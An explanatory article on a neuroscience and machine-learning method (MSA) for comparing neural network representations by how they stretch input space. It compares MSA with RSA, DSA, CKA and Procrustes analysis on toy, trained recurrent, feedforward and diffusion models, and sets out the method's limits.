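Suppose the two-unit network has a twin in which the units have swapped roles, so that the first forgets and the second remembers. After ten steps, the metrics of the original and the twin are diag(100, 4) and diag(4, 100). The values of λ are 25 and 1/25, and the similarity is 0.04. But the recurrent matrices, diag(1, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 1), differ only by an exchange of axes, so their DSA distance is zero. Both results are correct, because the networks have the same recurrent dynamics but retain different inputs. Linear CKA also separates this pair, with a score of 0.08 if the inputs are independent and equally variable, whereas CCA gives 1.

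The score does not depend on rotations of the state space, the units of the task variables, or bending that preserves distances along the surface. A flat sheet and the same sheet rolled into a spiral have an MSA similarity of 1, although they are very different under Procrustes analysis.

That invariance can hide differences that matter to a readout. An example in the paper's appendix wraps a sheet several times around a cylinder, so that different inputs land on exactly the same state. No readout could tell those inputs apart, yet MSA scores the wrapped sheet as identical to the flat one because it compares only how far apart each network places neighbouring inputs.

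### Results on trained networks

The main dynamical test used the task with two angles and a delay. Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino trained plain recurrent networks and state space models with two blocks, the first driving the second. The published equations for the two architectures have the same form, so the models differ mainly in their wiring and starting weights. The starting weights of the state space models favour long memory. The metric included time as well as the two angles.

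MSA grouped networks of the same architecture across random seeds and separated trained from untrained ones. RSA distinguished the two trained architectures, but it gave a trained recurrent network the same similarity to an untrained state space model as to a trained one. DSA was less sensitive still to the differences between models. Ranking the models by their similarity to the trained recurrent network gave these correlations between measures:

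| | RSA | DSA | MSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| DSA | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| MSA | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

MSA therefore falls between the geometric and the dynamical measure, as expected of a score that contains both spacing and velocity. The rankings cover only a handful of models, so a correlation of 0.8 may result from just one pair of models being ranked in a different order. As with the flip-flop networks, nobody knows how similar these networks really are, so a measure that shows more differences isn't necessarily more accurate.

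Comparing each model with itself at different moments was more informative. The recurrent network's geometry stayed nearly the same throughout the delay, while the state space model's changed. A changing geometry is consistent with a memory that the network passes along or rotates rather than holds at fixed points.

A second test used feedforward classifiers with one hidden layer. Some started with small weights and learned features suited to the task (the "rich" regime). Others started with large weights and largely kept their random features (the "lazy" regime). Procrustes analysis scored rich and lazy networks as nearly identical, whereas MSA gave them a low similarity, mostly because of differences near the boundaries between classes. But MSA, Procrustes analysis, RSA and a nonlinear version of CKA all ranked pairs of networks by similarity in the same order, so MSA added no information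 about which networks were most alike. The older scores also reflected the differences, but compressed them into a narrow range near 1.

Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino also applied the method to Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. They blended four text prompts in varying proportions and measured how the distribution of generated images changed with the blend. They also raised the guidance, a setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely. The geometry at first moved away from that of the unguided model, but past a certain level of guidance it began to move back.

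### When the stretching matters

Conjugate systems can have quite different metrics. Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino lift the planar Van der Pol oscillator onto a curved bowl by adding a third coordinate, −α²(x₁² + x₂²). This leaves the closed loop and its stability unchanged, but small steps of equal length in the plane now cover more distance on the bowl when they go away from the centre than when they go around it. With α = 0.5, the surface slopes at 45 degrees at a distance of 2 from the centre, and the similarity there is 0.71.

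Whether such a difference matters depends largely on noise. Suppose a readout estimates the two inputs of the earlier network from its state after ten steps, and each unit has measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1. The typical error is then 1/10 for u₁ and 1/2 for u₂. Lin and Kriegeskorte likewise say that representational geometry characterises how discriminable stimuli are. If measurement noise is alike in two networks, their MSA similarity at a given input limits how much their relative precision can vary between quantities. With a similarity of 0.5, the ratio of one network's error variance to the other's can be at most four times as large for one quantity as for another.

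If noise is added inside the network at every step, the metric alone is not enough to predict the errors. The metric gives the size of the signal, but the size of the noise depends on the recurrent dynamics. The first unit accumulates noise along with its input, so the typical error for u₁ after ten steps is 0.32 instead of 0.1. The error for u₂ increases less, from 0.5 to 0.58.

MSA is unaffected by any stretch that is equal in all directions, even if its size varies from input to input. Such stretches matter here because doubling all activity, for example, would halve the errors from a fixed amount of measurement noise. When there is only one variable, every stretch is of this kind, so MSA can't detect any differences.

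Reaction time is a similar case. Two networks that approach their inputs exponentially, one at rate 1 and the other at rate 0.5, have the same fixed points and are conjugate, but they take 2.3 and 4.6 units of time to cover 90% of the distance. That difference is important if an animal or a robot must act as soon as its output crosses a threshold, but incidental if the task scores only the final answer of a long trial. MSA applied at a single moment would miss the difference, because the slower network has stretched all its inputs by the same smaller factor. The version that includes time can detect it.

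That version can also exaggerate them. For example, two networks might encode a pair of angles identically during a delay, while their states drift at speeds of 0.001 and 0.01 in a direction that doesn't affect the memory. The drift is negligible in both, but the similarity is 0.1 because it depends only on the ratio of the speeds. If one network were perfectly still, the score would be 0. This problem is most likely in networks with good attractors. It also occurs when two networks suppress an irrelevant input but one suppresses it ten times as thoroughly.

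Very small ripples can have an equally large effect. The appendix describes a flat sheet with ripples that become finer and steeper as their height approaches zero. In that limit, the rippled sheet's Procrustes distance from the flat sheet approaches zero, but so does its MSA similarity to the flat sheet. Noise larger than the ripples would prevent any readout from detecting them.

A network may not use a stretch, even one that is real and large. Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino point out that MSA does not capture what later layers do with a representation, and they call their evidence mostly correlational. An intervention like the one on the context task would settle whether a particular difference in stretching affects behaviour.

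### Access to the network

For MSA, the researcher must know which variables describe the inputs, vary them continuously, and measure how each state responds, so a set of recorded states is not enough. This is easy with a trained network, because the researcher can compute the sensitivities by automatic differentiation or estimate them by rerunning a trial with a slightly different input and the same noise. The comparisons of small networks took at most a couple of hours on one consumer graphics card.

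The method suits some tasks poorly. A flip-flop network receives only pulses of 1 or −1, so its sensitivity to pulse size describes its response to inputs it never received in training. The starting state would be a more natural variable for this task.

In brain recordings, the researcher would first have to fit a smooth model of how activity depends on the task variables, which requires dense sampling. Procrustes analysis and CCA work with sparser data. Cayco Gajic and Pellegrino prove that small errors in the estimated sensitivities cause only small errors in the score if neither network flattens its inputs too severely. This result does not extend to small errors in the estimated states, because a fitted surface can pass close to every data point and still have the wrong slope between them.
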